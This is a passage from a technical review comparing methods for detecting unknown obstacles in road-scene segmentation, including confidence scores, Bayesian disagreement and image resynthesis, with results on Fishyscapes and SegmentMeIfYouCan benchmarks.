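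The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues state that it does not directly apply to images. A crate on the asphalt changes a small patch of an ordinary street scene, which is very different from multiplying the whole image by 100. The theorem is better read as a warning that nothing in a ReLU network forces confidence down as inputs become stranger. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence does fall in a radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points. When an input is far from all of those points, the network spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding an extra class to ordinary networks, with a logit that grows with the square of the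 network's features. The other logits grow only linearly, so far from the data the extra class gets the highest probability for almost any input. This guarantee, like the theorem, concerns inputs scaled towards infinity.

The best-documented problem with confidence scores on road images is false alarms at the boundaries between familiar things. Where the road meets the kerb, or a car stands in front of a wall, the predicted class changes, and the network splits its probability between the two classes along the boundary. This lowers the top probability and raises the entropy, so both scores flag the boundary. Such boundaries run through the whole image, while an obstacle may cover only a few hundred pixels. If just 1% of the normal pixels on Fishyscapes Lost and Found score higher than every unknown pixel, precision cannot exceed about 23%.

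Chan and colleagues' results on the Lost and Found recordings fit this explanation. Softmax confidence had an AP of 5.6% on the Fishyscapes validation images, where scoring covers almost the whole street scene, and 30.1% on the reduced Lost and Found set, where it covers only the road and the obstacles on it. The second test therefore excludes most outlines of buildings, cars and trees. But the two sets also contain different frames, and obstacles make up nearly three times as large a share of the scored pixels in the second, so the outlines probably explain only part of the gap.

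Jung and colleagues measured how such false alarms would affect the rest of the system. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the unknown pixels in the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, then applied it to the ordinary Cityscapes validation images, treating every flagged pixel as unknown. The network's mean IoU on the known classes fell from 80.3% to 19.2%, so a car using this threshold would no longer recognise much of the normal street.

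### Doubt between known classes

Softmax confidence did much better at finding the network's ordinary mistakes. Blum and colleagues tested this on difficult street images from four sources, many of them taken in fog, where the scores had to detect every pixel the network misclassified. They ignored void pixels, so nearly all the errors were confusions among the known classes. The network's mean IoU on these images was only 45.5%, and a random score had an AP of 38.9%. Maximum softmax probability reached 67.4% and entropy 68.4%. The other scores ranged from 58.0% to 73.8%, and Blum and colleagues found none that was significantly better than the rest.

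A network with dropout has the highest figure, and its mean IoU on the same images was 30.3%. A network that makes more mistakes also has a higher chance level, so its lead over softmax may be partly an artefact. The softmax scores closed almost half the gap between chance and a perfect AP. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, maximum softmax probability closed about 1.5% of the gap, although that test is harder for any score because unknown pixels are rare.

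The network's training may explain the contrast. The training images contain many blurred edges, distant figures and other pixels that could belong to either of two known classes. Confident errors on these pixels raise the loss, so the network learns to divide its probability between the candidates. When it mistakes a rider for a person, it is likely to have still assigned some probability to "rider". None of the 19 classes is correct for an unknown object, so the object gets a low top probability only if it happens to resemble two or more classes about equally.

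### Scores taken before the softmax

Defenders of the network's own output can reply that the fault lies in the softmax and not in the network. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed to skip it and use the highest logit directly:

$$s_z(x) = -\max_c f_z^c(x)$$

This score, called *MaxLogit*, separates the pixels with logits (2, −4, −4) and (12, 6, 6) because their top values are 2 and 12. Training doesn't guarantee that this difference is meaningful. The loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, so it doesn't directly fix their overall level. Only tests can establish whether familiar objects have higher top logits.

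Hendrycks and colleagues first had large image classifiers in mind. A network with a thousand classes may divide its probability among several similar breeds of dog, which makes an ordinary dog look unfamiliar. The logits for those breeds can all be high at once, so the top logit stays high. For a network with 365 types of scene, MaxLogit raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the gain was only 0.14 points.

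Their road tests used the CAOS sets, and they trained a separate network for each. On StreetHazards, the simulated set, AP rose from 6.6% to 10.6% and FPR95 fell from 33.7% to 26.5%. On BDD-Anomaly, AP rose from 3.7% to 5.4% and FPR95 fell from 24.5% to 14.0%. They computed the measures for each image and then averaged them, so these figures can't be compared with those from benchmarks that pool all pixels. They also tried using the probability of the "background" class, which holds everything that fits no other class. It did worse than softmax confidence on both sets, with an FPR95 of 69.0% on StreetHazards.

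StreetHazards has only 12 training classes, so having many similar classes can hardly explain the gain there. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest another reason, which they call a "hand-off". At the edge between a road and a car, the road logit falls while the car logit rises. If both are 8 where they cross, each class gets a probability of about 50%, but the top logit is still 8. MaxLogit should therefore raise fewer false alarms along outlines, and their example images show fewer, though still many.

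MaxLogit compares all pixels on one scale, whatever their predicted class. Jung and colleagues found that this causes errors, because the typical top logit differs a great deal between classes. Suppose that genuine road pixels average 20 with a standard deviation of 2, and genuine train pixels average 10 with the same deviation. A crate that the network labels as road with a top logit of 14 then looks more familiar than a typical train. Jung and colleagues correct for this with the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the top logits that the network assigns to each predicted class $c$ in the training images. (This $\sigma_c$ is not the softmax probability.) The *standardized max logit* is

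$$S_z(x) = \frac{\max_c f_z^c(x) - \mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class of the pixel, and the anomaly score is $-S_z(x)$. The crate now gets −3 and the typical train pixel 0, so the crate stands out.

Two further steps adjust the scores. To deal with outlines, the first replaces the scores in a band along each boundary between predicted classes with averages of nearby scores from outside the band, working inwards from the band's outer edge. The second smooths the whole score map to deal with stray pixels. Jung and colleagues compared the complete method with the simpler scores on one network trained on Cityscapes. *Road Anomaly* is the collection of 60 web images that was later expanded into RoadAnomaly21. The entries give AP and FPR95 in per cent.

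| Score | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | Fishyscapes Static, validation | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.0 / 45.6 | 14.2 / 34.1 | 20.6 / 68.4 |
| Softmax entropy | 13.9 / 44.9 | 21.8 / 33.7 | 22.4 / 68.2 |
| MaxLogit | 18.8 / 38.1 | 28.0 / 28.5 | 24.4 / 64.9 |
| Standardized max logit, with both further steps | 36.6 / 14.5 | 48.7 / 16.8 | 25.8 / 49.7 |

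On the first set, standardization alone brought AP to 27.6% and FPR95 to 15.5%, so it accounts for nearly all of the drop in false alarms. The two further steps produced the rest of the gain in AP. When Jung and colleagues applied the same two steps to softmax confidence, AP rose by only about one point and FPR95 got worse. With MaxLogit, both measures got worse. Averaging neighbouring scores makes sense only if a given score means the same thing for every class. The threshold test on Cityscapes also improved, from a mean IoU of 19.2% to 68.7%.

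These steps add little computing time. The network alone took 60.5 ms per image on a desktop graphics card, standardization added less than 1 ms, and the complete method took 75.0 ms. On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test, the method reached an AP of 31.1%, against 1.8% for softmax confidence. The best entry that Jung and colleagues list reached 34.3%, but it needed retraining and void pixels as examples of the unknown, and its mean IoU on Cityscapes was about ten points lower.

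The gain depends on the network and the scenes. With three smaller backbones (the part of a network that turns the image into features), the complete method reached an AP of only 14.4% to 18.5% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. With one of them, MaxLogit had a higher FPR95 than softmax confidence. On Road Anomaly, the complete method beat plain softmax by only five points of AP, and about half the normal pixels still scored above the threshold for 95% recall. Standardization may have helped so much less there because the class averages come from Cityscapes images, which share a camera set-up with Fishyscapes Lost and Found, while the Road Anomaly pictures come from all over the web. Jung and colleagues also warn that the smoothing step may erase obstacles so small that they look like noise.

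## The view that disagreement between models reveals the unknown

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training images about equally well. Networks with these settings should give similar answers on roads and cars, which have thousands of labelled examples, but different answers on a mattress, because the training images don't determine how to label it. The core of the Bayesian case is that an engineer could run several such networks and flag the pixels on which they disagree.

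Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise in the observations. *Epistemic* uncertainty is uncertainty about the model, and enough data would remove it. An unknown object is a case of missing data, so the epistemic part should reveal it. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, point out that a single trained network captures only the aleatoric part, because its probabilities take no account of doubt about its own weights. The Bayesian remedy is to average over the weights:

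$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $w$ is a setting of the weights, and $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the *posterior*, the probability of each setting given the data. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network, so researchers obtain the settings $w_1, \dots, w_T$ by methods that need less computation.

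### Dropout and ensembles

*Dropout* is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at every step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but in *Monte Carlo dropout* they leave it on and run the same image through the network several times, getting a slightly different answer each time. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a known probabilistic model. Each pass then counts as a draw from an approximate posterior.

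Gal and Ghahramani's proof assumes dropout before every layer of weights. Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, found that dropout after every convolution layer made a large segmentation network prohibitively slow to train. They used only four dropout layers, each of which switched off half the units. They put all four in the middle of the network because of an earlier hypothesis that the simple features in the first layers hardly differ between plausible models. Everything before the first dropout layer is therefore identical in every pass, so the predictions can vary less than they would with dropout before every layer.

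A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposes it as a simple alternative to Bayesian methods. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) explains that an ensemble is not strictly Bayesian because its members are whatever solutions training reached, and their spread need not match the posterior. In practice, the ensemble can still roughly approximate the posterior.

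### Measuring the disagreement

Let $p_t^c$ be the probability that pass or member $t$ gives to class $c$ at some pixel, and $\bar p^c$ the average over all $T$ of them. *Predictive entropy* is the entropy of that average:

$$\hat H = -\sum_c \bar p^c \log \bar p^c$$

It mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. As Shoeb and colleagues note, a high value may only mean that a familiar pixel is ambiguous. *Mutual information* isolates the disagreement by subtracting the average entropy of the individual answers:

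$$\hat I = \hat H - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(-\sum_c p_t^c \log p_t^c\right)$$

The table works this out for two members and two classes, road and sidewalk. The probability not shown goes to the other class.

| Pixel | Member 1 | Member 2 | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crate that both label as road | 97% road | 99% road | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.003 |
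| Blurred kerb | 50% road | 50% road | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Crate that splits the members | 98% road | 98% sidewalk | 0.693 | 0.098 | 0.595 |

Mutual information is low at the kerb, where softmax entropy is high. It is also low on the first crate, because both members confidently classify the crate as road. Adding members doesn't help if they make the same mistake. Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so it is low wherever the averaged prediction is confident.

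Blum and colleagues and Chan and colleagues both misprint this formula in their benchmark papers. Multiplied out, its last term should be $+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t,c} p_t^c \log p_t^c$, as Mukhoti and Gal have it, but both papers print a minus sign. Since the logarithm of a probability is negative, the printed version adds the two entropies instead of subtracting one from the other. The kerb would then score 1.386 and the crate that splits the members 0.791, when the crate should score higher. Both papers call the score mutual information, so the error is probably in the text and not in the calculations.

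Mukhoti and Gal compared the two measures on ordinary Cityscapes images. In their example images, predictive entropy was high along the outlines of cars and pedestrians, while mutual information was high inside regions that were difficult for the network, such as the bonnet of the recording car. They also divided the images into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and checked how many of the inaccurate patches each score marked as uncertain. Softmax entropy from an ordinary network marked 70.7%. In a network with dropout, predictive entropy marked 89.6% and mutual information marked 67.2%.

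Repeated passes thus helped to find the network's errors, but disagreement between the passes was not the better signal. In the test on difficult street images by Blum and colleagues, the dropout network's leading AP of 73.8% also came from predictive entropy, while mutual information reached 70.4%. A defender of mutual information would expect this, because mistakes between two known classes are often aleatoric. The claim for mutual information concerns unknown objects, and neither test measured how well it detects them.

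### Opposite results on the benchmarks

Dropout clearly beat softmax confidence on Fishyscapes but did much worse on RoadObstacle21. The rows below give AP and FPR95 in per cent. Dropout and the ensemble both use mutual information as the score. The first three rows come from Blum and colleagues, who did not test an ensemble, and the rest come from Chan and colleagues.

| Test set | Chance AP | Maximum softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
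|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, hidden test | 0.3 | 1.8 / 44.8 | 9.8 / 38.5 | Not tested |
| Fishyscapes Static | 2.5 | 12.9 / 39.8 | 48.7 / 15.5 | Not tested |
| Fishyscapes Web, June 2019 | 2.8 | 17.8 / 38.1 | 54.7 / 15.3 | Not tested |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 0.28 | 5.6 / 40.5 | 14.4 / 47.8 | 0.3 / 90.4 |
| Lost and Found, reduced set | 0.78 | 30.1 / 33.2 | 36.2 / 36.0 | 2.9 / 82.0 |
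| RoadAnomaly21 | 14.4 | 28.0 / 72.0 | 28.9 / 69.5 | 17.7 / 91.1 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.31 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 3.7 / 50.6 | 1.1 / 77.2 |

Softmax entropy also stayed far below dropout on Fishyscapes. Dropout's lead does not seem to depend on how the organisers pasted the objects, because its AP on the Web part was 52.1% in March 2019 and 54.7% after they changed the pasting in June.

In the comparison by Chan and colleagues, dropout has both a higher AP and a higher FPR95 than softmax on the two Lost and Found sets. Its top-ranked pixels are more often real obstacles, but it ranks the hardest obstacles lower than softmax does.

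On RoadObstacle21, dropout and the ensemble missed more obstacles than softmax confidence did. At an overlap threshold of 0.25, the most lenient that Chan and colleagues use, dropout missed 351 of the 388 obstacles, the ensemble 335 and softmax confidence 255. Dropout also raised 2,782 false alarms, or about 8.5 per image, and the ensemble 3,758, or about 11.5. The ranking that Shoeb and colleagues published in 2025 places dropout 23rd and the ensemble 24th of 25 entries on this set, and lists a slightly different AP of 4.9% for dropout.

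### Shared mistakes and strange roads

The members of an ensemble share an architecture and learn from the same images and labels. If training has taught all of them that a grey patch surrounded by asphalt is road, they will all label a grey plank on the road as road too. The training loss rewards neither low confidence on unknown objects nor disagreement about them. The Bayesian argument assumes that the members will disagree about such objects even without that reward.

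The ensemble's FPR95 of 77.2% on RoadObstacle21 fits this explanation. The lowest-scoring 5% of obstacle pixels scored below 77.2% of the road pixels, so the members agreed more closely on them than on most of the road. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, although the score alone doesn't show which label the members agreed on.

Unfamiliar road surfaces may cause the opposite error. Epistemic uncertainty should rise wherever training data are missing, and Cityscapes has few gravel or brick roads like those in RoadObstacle21. The Bayesian argument therefore implies that the members should disagree about gravel as well as crates. An engineer who wants to detect only the crates would then get false alarms even though the method is working as intended.

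Dropout's results fit this pattern. On the Lost and Found recordings, which resemble Cityscapes, dropout had a higher AP than softmax, but on RoadObstacle21 its AP was only about a quarter of the softmax figure. The ensemble's results do not fit, because it also failed on the familiar roads, with an AP no better than chance on the Fishyscapes validation images.

Outlines are a weaker explanation. Mutual information is zero on a boundary where every member gives the same probabilities, however uncertain they are. It rises if the members place the boundary slightly differently, because they then give the pixels in between confident but conflicting labels. Yet dropout seems to suffer less from outlines than softmax does. Softmax's AP is more than five times as high on the reduced Lost and Found set, which leaves out most outlines, as on the Fishyscapes validation images, while dropout's is only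 two and a half times as high. RoadObstacle21 also leaves outlines out, so they cannot account for dropout's failure there.

A chance-level result is odd for an ensemble, because each member also produces ordinary softmax probabilities, which usually beat chance by a wide margin. The misprinted sign probably did not cause this, since adding the entropies would have given a score much like softmax entropy, which ranks obstacles better than chance on the same kind of recordings. The more likely cause is mutual information as a score, or the particular networks. Chan and colleagues list no result for the ensemble's averaged probabilities, so their test does not rule out that averaging several networks would improve softmax confidence.

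### Different networks behind the scores

Chan and colleagues tested softmax confidence and dropout on different networks, so their comparison on RoadObstacle21 also reflects differences between the networks. For softmax confidence, they used a DeepLabv3+ network with a WideResNet38 backbone and a mean IoU of 90.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. For dropout, they followed the Fishyscapes set-up and used a DeepLabv3+ network with an Xception backbone, whose mean IoU they list as 80.3%.

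Even that figure may be too high. In the Fishyscapes paper, 80.3% belongs to the ordinary network, which has an Xception-71 backbone. Blum and colleagues built their dropout network on the smaller Xception-65 and measured a mean IoU of 73.8%. (The dropout network of Mukhoti and Gal had reached 78.1%, about one point below its ordinary counterpart.)

The weaker network might explain much of dropout's failure on unfamiliar roads. Chan and colleagues name three methods that fall below softmax on RoadObstacle21 but not on RoadAnomaly21: dropout, a classifier trained on void pixels, and a score for how unusual the network's features are. All three ran on an Xception backbone. But a backbone of this strength does not necessarily make a method fail. A method that rebuilds the image and looks for errors reached an AP of 37.2% on RoadObstacle21 with a segmentation network whose mean IoU was 79.9%.

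On Fishyscapes, by contrast, the dropout network was the weaker of the two, yet it had about five times the AP of maximum softmax probability on the hidden Lost and Found test. That makes its lead harder to dismiss. However, Blum and colleagues trained the dropout network themselves and used published weights for the softmax network. They give no anomaly results for softmax confidence on their retrained network, so the new training may have contributed to the gain.

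Chan and colleagues state that the ensemble's members share an architecture and differ in their starting weights, but they don't identify the network, and their list of backbones, accuracies and running times omits the ensemble. Its scores are therefore weak evidence against ensembles in general, because they may reflect the quality of its members rather than the method. A fair test would compute softmax confidence, predictive entropy and mutual information on the same networks. Shoeb and colleagues tested several simple scores on one modern network in 2025, but included neither dropout nor an ensemble.

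Dropout is slow whatever the network, because it needs several passes per image. Chan and colleagues measured 19.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 270 metres. The void classifier, which also uses an Xception backbone but needs only one pass, took 2.0 seconds.

### Dirichlet networks

A *Dirichlet network* is meant to express the same kind of doubt in a single pass. As Blum and colleagues explain, Malinin and Gales had argued in 2018 that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are meaningful only for inputs that resemble the training data. Unfamiliar inputs need a third kind, *distributional* uncertainty. Instead of one set of class probabilities, the network describes a whole distribution over possible sets, the Dirichlet distribution:

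$$\text{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha) \propto \prod_c \mu_c^{\alpha_c - 1}, \qquad \alpha_c = e^{f^c(x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a set of class probabilities and $f^c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$. The average of this distribution is $\alpha_c / \sum_{c'} \alpha_{c'}$, which is the softmax probability. The sum of all $\alpha_c$ also reflects the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. With three classes, $\alpha = (100, 100, 100)$ and $\alpha = (1, 1, 1)$ both average to one third per class. The first distribution is concentrated near an even split, which suits a familiar pixel that could belong to any of the classes. The second makes every set of probabilities equally likely, which suits an unfamiliar object.

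The network learns this difference from examples. Its training loss pulls the distribution towards a sharp peak at the correct class on familiar pixels and towards $\alpha = (1, \dots, 1)$ on unfamiliar ones, while a third term helps keep the ordinary classification accurate. Blum and colleagues used the void pixels of Cityscapes as the unfamiliar examples and the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution as the anomaly score. Training was unstable, and to make it converge they had to cut the weight of the two Dirichlet terms to a tenth and initialise almost the whole network with pretrained weights.

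The Dirichlet network reached an AP of 34.3% on the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test, more than three times that of any other method Blum and colleagues compared. The void classifier learned from the same void pixels but reached 10.3%, so the stand-in examples alone do not explain the lead. Blum and colleagues also saw in the example images that the Dirichlet network could tell unknown objects from street scenery that merely looked new. They take this as support for treating distributional uncertainty separately. Plain disagreement between models would be expected to miss the difference between unknown objects and new scenery.

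The network's other results were much worse. Its FPR95 on the same test was 47.4%, slightly higher than softmax's. On Static, its AP was 31.3%, compared with 48.7% for dropout and 45.0% for the void classifier, and its FPR95 was 84.6%. On the March version of Web, its FPR95 was 93.6%, close to the 95% that random scores give. Its mean IoU on Cityscapes fell from 80.3% to 70.5%, so it also became worse at recognising ordinary traffic.

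*Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies a related idea using the Beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet distribution. The network trains on Cityscapes and 46,751 stand-in examples from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, chosen so that their labels do not overlap with the known classes. The tests cover Fishyscapes, Road Anomaly and SegmentMeIfYouCan. On example images from Road Anomaly, the paper reports sharper outlines around unknown objects and fewer responses elsewhere than with other uncertainty estimates. Like the Dirichlet network, this one was trained on stand-ins for unknown objects, so its results cannot show that disagreement among models trained only on the known classes reveals unknown objects.

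## The view that unknown objects show up when the image is rebuilt

In *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019) proposed finding unknown objects by rebuilding the image from a segmentation network's labels, a method known as *image resynthesis*. They reason that the network will give an unknown object a false label, and that an image rebuilt from false labels will look clearly different from the original. If the network labels a crate as road, for example, a second network working from the labels alone will generate bare asphalt where the photograph has a crate, so comparing the two images reveals the crate. The second network receives only the top label for each pixel, not its probability, so the method can work even when the first network is confident in a wrong label. A softmax score misses such an error, and so does an ensemble if all its members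 make the same mistake.

### From the label map back to an image

Let $\hat y(x)$ be the map of top labels for image $x$, $g$ the network that turns labels into an image (the *generator*) and $d$ the network that compares the two images (the *discrepancy network*). The anomaly score at pixel $z$ is

$$s_z(x) = d_z\big(\hat y(x),\; g(\hat y(x)),\; x\big)$$

Lis and colleagues used two existing segmentation networks to produce label maps, Bayesian SegNet and PSPNet, both trained on the American street scenes of BDD100K. Their generator, pix2pixHD, was trained on Cityscapes to turn label maps into realistic street images of 1024 × 512 pixels.

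The discrepancy network has to learn which differences between the original and rebuilt images matter. Subtracting one image from the other would not work, because the label "car" doesn't specify colour. A red car may be rebuilt in grey, and subtraction would flag it along with the crate. The discrepancy network extracts features from both images with VGG, a network pretrained on general photographs, and from the label map with a separate small network. At several resolutions, it combines the three sets of features and computes how closely the two images' features match at each point. A decoder turns the results into a score for every pixel.

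Training the discrepancy network requires no real unknown objects. Lis and colleagues took the correct label maps of Cityscapes, gave randomly chosen objects a different label from the same list, and used the generator to produce an image from each altered map. If they changed a car's label to person, for example, the photograph showed a car and the generated image showed something more like a person. The network was trained to mark the pixels inside the outlines of the altered objects, so it learned to react to a wrong kind of object but not to a wrong colour.

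Example images suggest that the discrepancy network learned to flag mislabelled objects rather than all foreground objects, even though this procedure alters only foreground objects. The network flagged the pedestrians that SegNet had failed to label, and it flagged nothing where PSPNet had labelled the people correctly.

The method fails when an unknown object resembles the class it is mistaken for. In two of the examples, the segmentation network labelled animals as people and a load of hay as vegetation, and the discrepancy network missed both. Lis and colleagues reply that the vehicle would still detect the obstacle from the label map. That answer is fair if the car only has to avoid a collision, but the benchmarks count such an object as missed. The discrepancy network also made the opposite error, flagging an unusual fence and a dark sky, both of which belong to known classes.

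The comparison is much easier when the whole label map is wrong than when an unknown object makes only a small part of it wrong. The whole map can be wrong in an *adversarial attack*, where someone alters an image in ways a person would not notice so that the network mislabels it. On attacked Cityscapes images, a simple comparison of edge directions between the original and the rebuilt image detected the attack with an AUROC of 98% to 100%.

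### Why plain autoencoders did worse

Earlier methods rebuilt the image with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. If it is trained only on normal scenes, it should reconstruct an unknown object, such as a crate, badly. Lis and colleagues found that autoencoders instead tend to learn general image compression and return a slightly worse copy of any input, with the crate still in it. An image rebuilt from a label map leaves the crate out because the map has no way to represent it.

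Lis and colleagues tested a small autoencoder that Creusot and Munawar had designed in 2015 to find obstacles on highways. It reconstructs patches of 8 × 8 pixels through a hidden layer of 20 units and was trained only on patches of empty road. On Lost and Found, it detected only the edges of obstacles, probably because a patch from the smooth middle of an object looks much like a patch of smooth asphalt. It did very well on zebras, whose stripes create many edges.

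*Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) lists the AUROC of the original resynthesis method as 82% on Lost and Found, 93% on the same set when only the road counts, and 83% on Road Anomaly. The autoencoder scored lower in all three tests. The gap was smaller when only the road counted, but the autoencoder did badly on Road Anomaly because the road textures were unfamiliar. Dropout and an ensemble of four networks also scored lower than resynthesis.

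The resynthesis method again looks much worse when measured by AP than by AUROC. Di Biase and colleagues rebuilt it with better segmentation and generator networks, which raised its AUROC on Lost and Found to 93%. On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test, the same version had an AP of only 5.7%.

### Erasing whatever lies on the road

A generator given only the label "road" produces a surface like the roads in its training images. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, avoid this by using the surface in the photograph. They erase a piece of the road and use an *inpainting* network, which fills holes in images, to reconstruct it from its surroundings. If the piece contained a crate, the network fills the hole with road.

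The method takes the road's location from labels or a segmentation network. It then moves a window of 200 × 200 pixels across the road and erases the road inside it, and an inpainting network fills the hole using a surrounding area of 400 × 400 pixels. Erasing the whole road at once would remove all evidence of what its surface looked like. However, if a window covers only part of an obstacle, the network may extend the obstacle into the hole. Neighbouring windows therefore overlap by 70%, so at least one is likely to cover the whole object.

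Each pixel is thus filled in several times, and the results are averaged. A window of width $s$ centred at $(u_j, v_j)$ contributes to the pixel at $(u, v)$ in proportion to

$$1 - \frac{2}{s}\max\big(|u-u_j|,\,|v-v_j|\big)$$

With $s = 200$, a window centred on the pixel gets full weight and one centred 50 pixels away gets half. Windows whose edge runs through the pixel get no weight, because they are the most likely to have cut an obstacle in two.

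The discrepancy network then compares the photograph with the erased version. It no longer receives a label map, and it has new training examples. Lis and colleagues cut small people, vehicles, traffic lights and traffic signs out of Cityscapes images and pasted them onto the road as obstacles. The pasting left sharp outlines that made the network oversensitive to fine texture, so the researchers blurred the training images and added noise to imitate rough surfaces.

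On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found test, scored only on the road, the method reached an AP of 91.3% and an FPR95 of 1.0% when it was given the true road area. When a segmentation network supplied the road area, AP fell to 84.8% and FPR95 rose to 99.1%, because the network had missed part of the road and the method never searched there. Lis and colleagues argue that this is safe, because the car would not plan a path through an area it does not recognise as road. Their argument depends on the route planner using the same road area as the obstacle detector.

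### Confidence as one input among several

Di Biase and colleagues start from the different ways a segmentation network gets an unknown object wrong. It may give the whole object one false label, such as "person" for a bird, or merge it with the background, such as labelling boxes on the street as road. In both cases the network is often confident, so softmax entropy stays low, but the rebuilt image looks wrong. The network may also split the object into several classes, such as labelling a dog as part person, part vegetation and part terrain. Entropy is then high, but the generator can't produce a sensible image from the mixed labels, which makes comparison with the original harder. Entropy and image comparison therefore tend to catch different errors.

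Their method, *SynBoost*, gives the discrepancy network three extra maps. The first is softmax entropy. The second, *softmax distance*, measures how close the two most probable classes are:

$$D_z(x) = 1 - \sigma_{(1)} + \sigma_{(2)}$$

Here $\sigma_{(1)}$ and $\sigma_{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest class probabilities at the pixel. With 97.7% for person and 1.8% for rider, the distance is 0.04, and with an even split between two classes it is 1. The third map, the *perceptual difference*, compares the photograph $x$ with the rebuilt image $r$ in the feature layers of VGG:

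$$V(x,r) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{M_i}\,\big\| F^{(i)}(x) - F^{(i)}(r) \big\|_1$$

where $F^{(i)}$ is the output of layer $i$ and $M_i$ its number of elements. These features depend more on content and structure than on colour, so a repainted car should change them less than a missing crate.

Swapped labels train this network poorly because they imitate only the case in which a whole object gets one false label. The swapped objects also do not coincide with high uncertainty, so the network cannot learn from them how to use the new maps. Di Biase and colleagues therefore added objects from the Cityscapes void class as examples of anomalies. Finally, SynBoost takes a weighted average of the discrepancy network's output and the three maps, with weights found by trial. The segmentation network needs no retraining and keeps its mean IoU of 83.5%.

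On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test, SynBoost had an AP of 43.2% and an FPR95 of 15.8%. It beat the Dirichlet network, which had led the earlier comparison, on both measures. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a similar method for highways, in which Ohgushi and colleagues combine entropy with the perceptual difference and then refine the result within small regions of similar pixels.

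### Results on and off the road

Chan and colleagues tested all three methods. The table gives AP, FPR95 and average component F1 in per cent. Road inpainting searches only the road, so it has no results on the sets scored on the whole scene.

| Test set | Maximum softmax | Image resynthesis | Road inpainting | SynBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0 / 72.0 / 5.9 | 52.3 / 25.9 / 12.9 | – | 56.4 / 61.9 / 11.5 |
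| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7 / 16.6 / 6.9 | 37.2 / 4.7 / 9.5 | 52.6 / 47.1 / 40.2 | 70.3 / 3.1 / 40.4 |
| Lost and Found, reduced set | 30.1 / 33.2 / 13.4 | 57.1 / 8.8 / 21.5 | 83.0 / 35.7 / 56.9 | 81.8 / 4.6 / 53.0 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 5.6 / 40.5 / 1.8 | 5.1 / 29.8 / 4.1 | – | 64.9 / 30.9 / 38.0 |

Resynthesis has a much higher AP than softmax confidence on three of the four sets, even though it ran on a weaker segmentation network. On the fourth, the Fishyscapes validation images, its AP of 5.1% is slightly below softmax's.

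In their inpainting paper, Lis and colleagues scored the same 100 images on the road alone. Resynthesis reached an AP of 64.4%, compared with 29.4% for softmax entropy. Most of the false alarms that lowered its whole-scene score so much must therefore have been off the road, where the generator has to produce house fronts, trees and parked cars from a few flat areas of colour. Obstacles make up a larger share of the pixels when only the road is counted, but that difference is far too small to explain a twelvefold rise in AP.

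Some of the false alarms that Lis and colleagues saw in 2019 were in fact unknown objects, such as a rubbish bin that nobody had labelled as an obstacle. Missing labels of this kind cannot explain much of the Fishyscapes result, because Blum and colleagues excluded objects that fit no Cityscapes class from the scoring.

Resynthesis does less well when objects are counted. On RoadAnomaly21, at the lowest overlap threshold of 0.25, it detected 167 of the 262 objects, compared with 58 for softmax confidence, but it also produced 1,187 false components in 100 images, compared with 681 for softmax. On RoadObstacle21 it detected 102 of the 388 obstacles, fewer than the 133 that softmax detected, although its AP was more than twice as high. The gain in AP may come mainly from large obstacles, which contribute the most pixels.

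Road inpainting found 309 of those obstacles at the same threshold, more than any other method in the comparison, and raised 580 false alarms. SynBoost found 255 and raised 352. Inpainting's FPR95 of 47.1% is inconsistent with its other scores, probably again because it did not search the whole road.

A method that retrains the segmentation network on stand-ins for unknown objects had the best AP on both new datasets (85.5% on RoadAnomaly21 and 85.1% on RoadObstacle21). SynBoost scored higher than it on the two sets taken from Lost and Found.

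### How much the rebuilt image contributes

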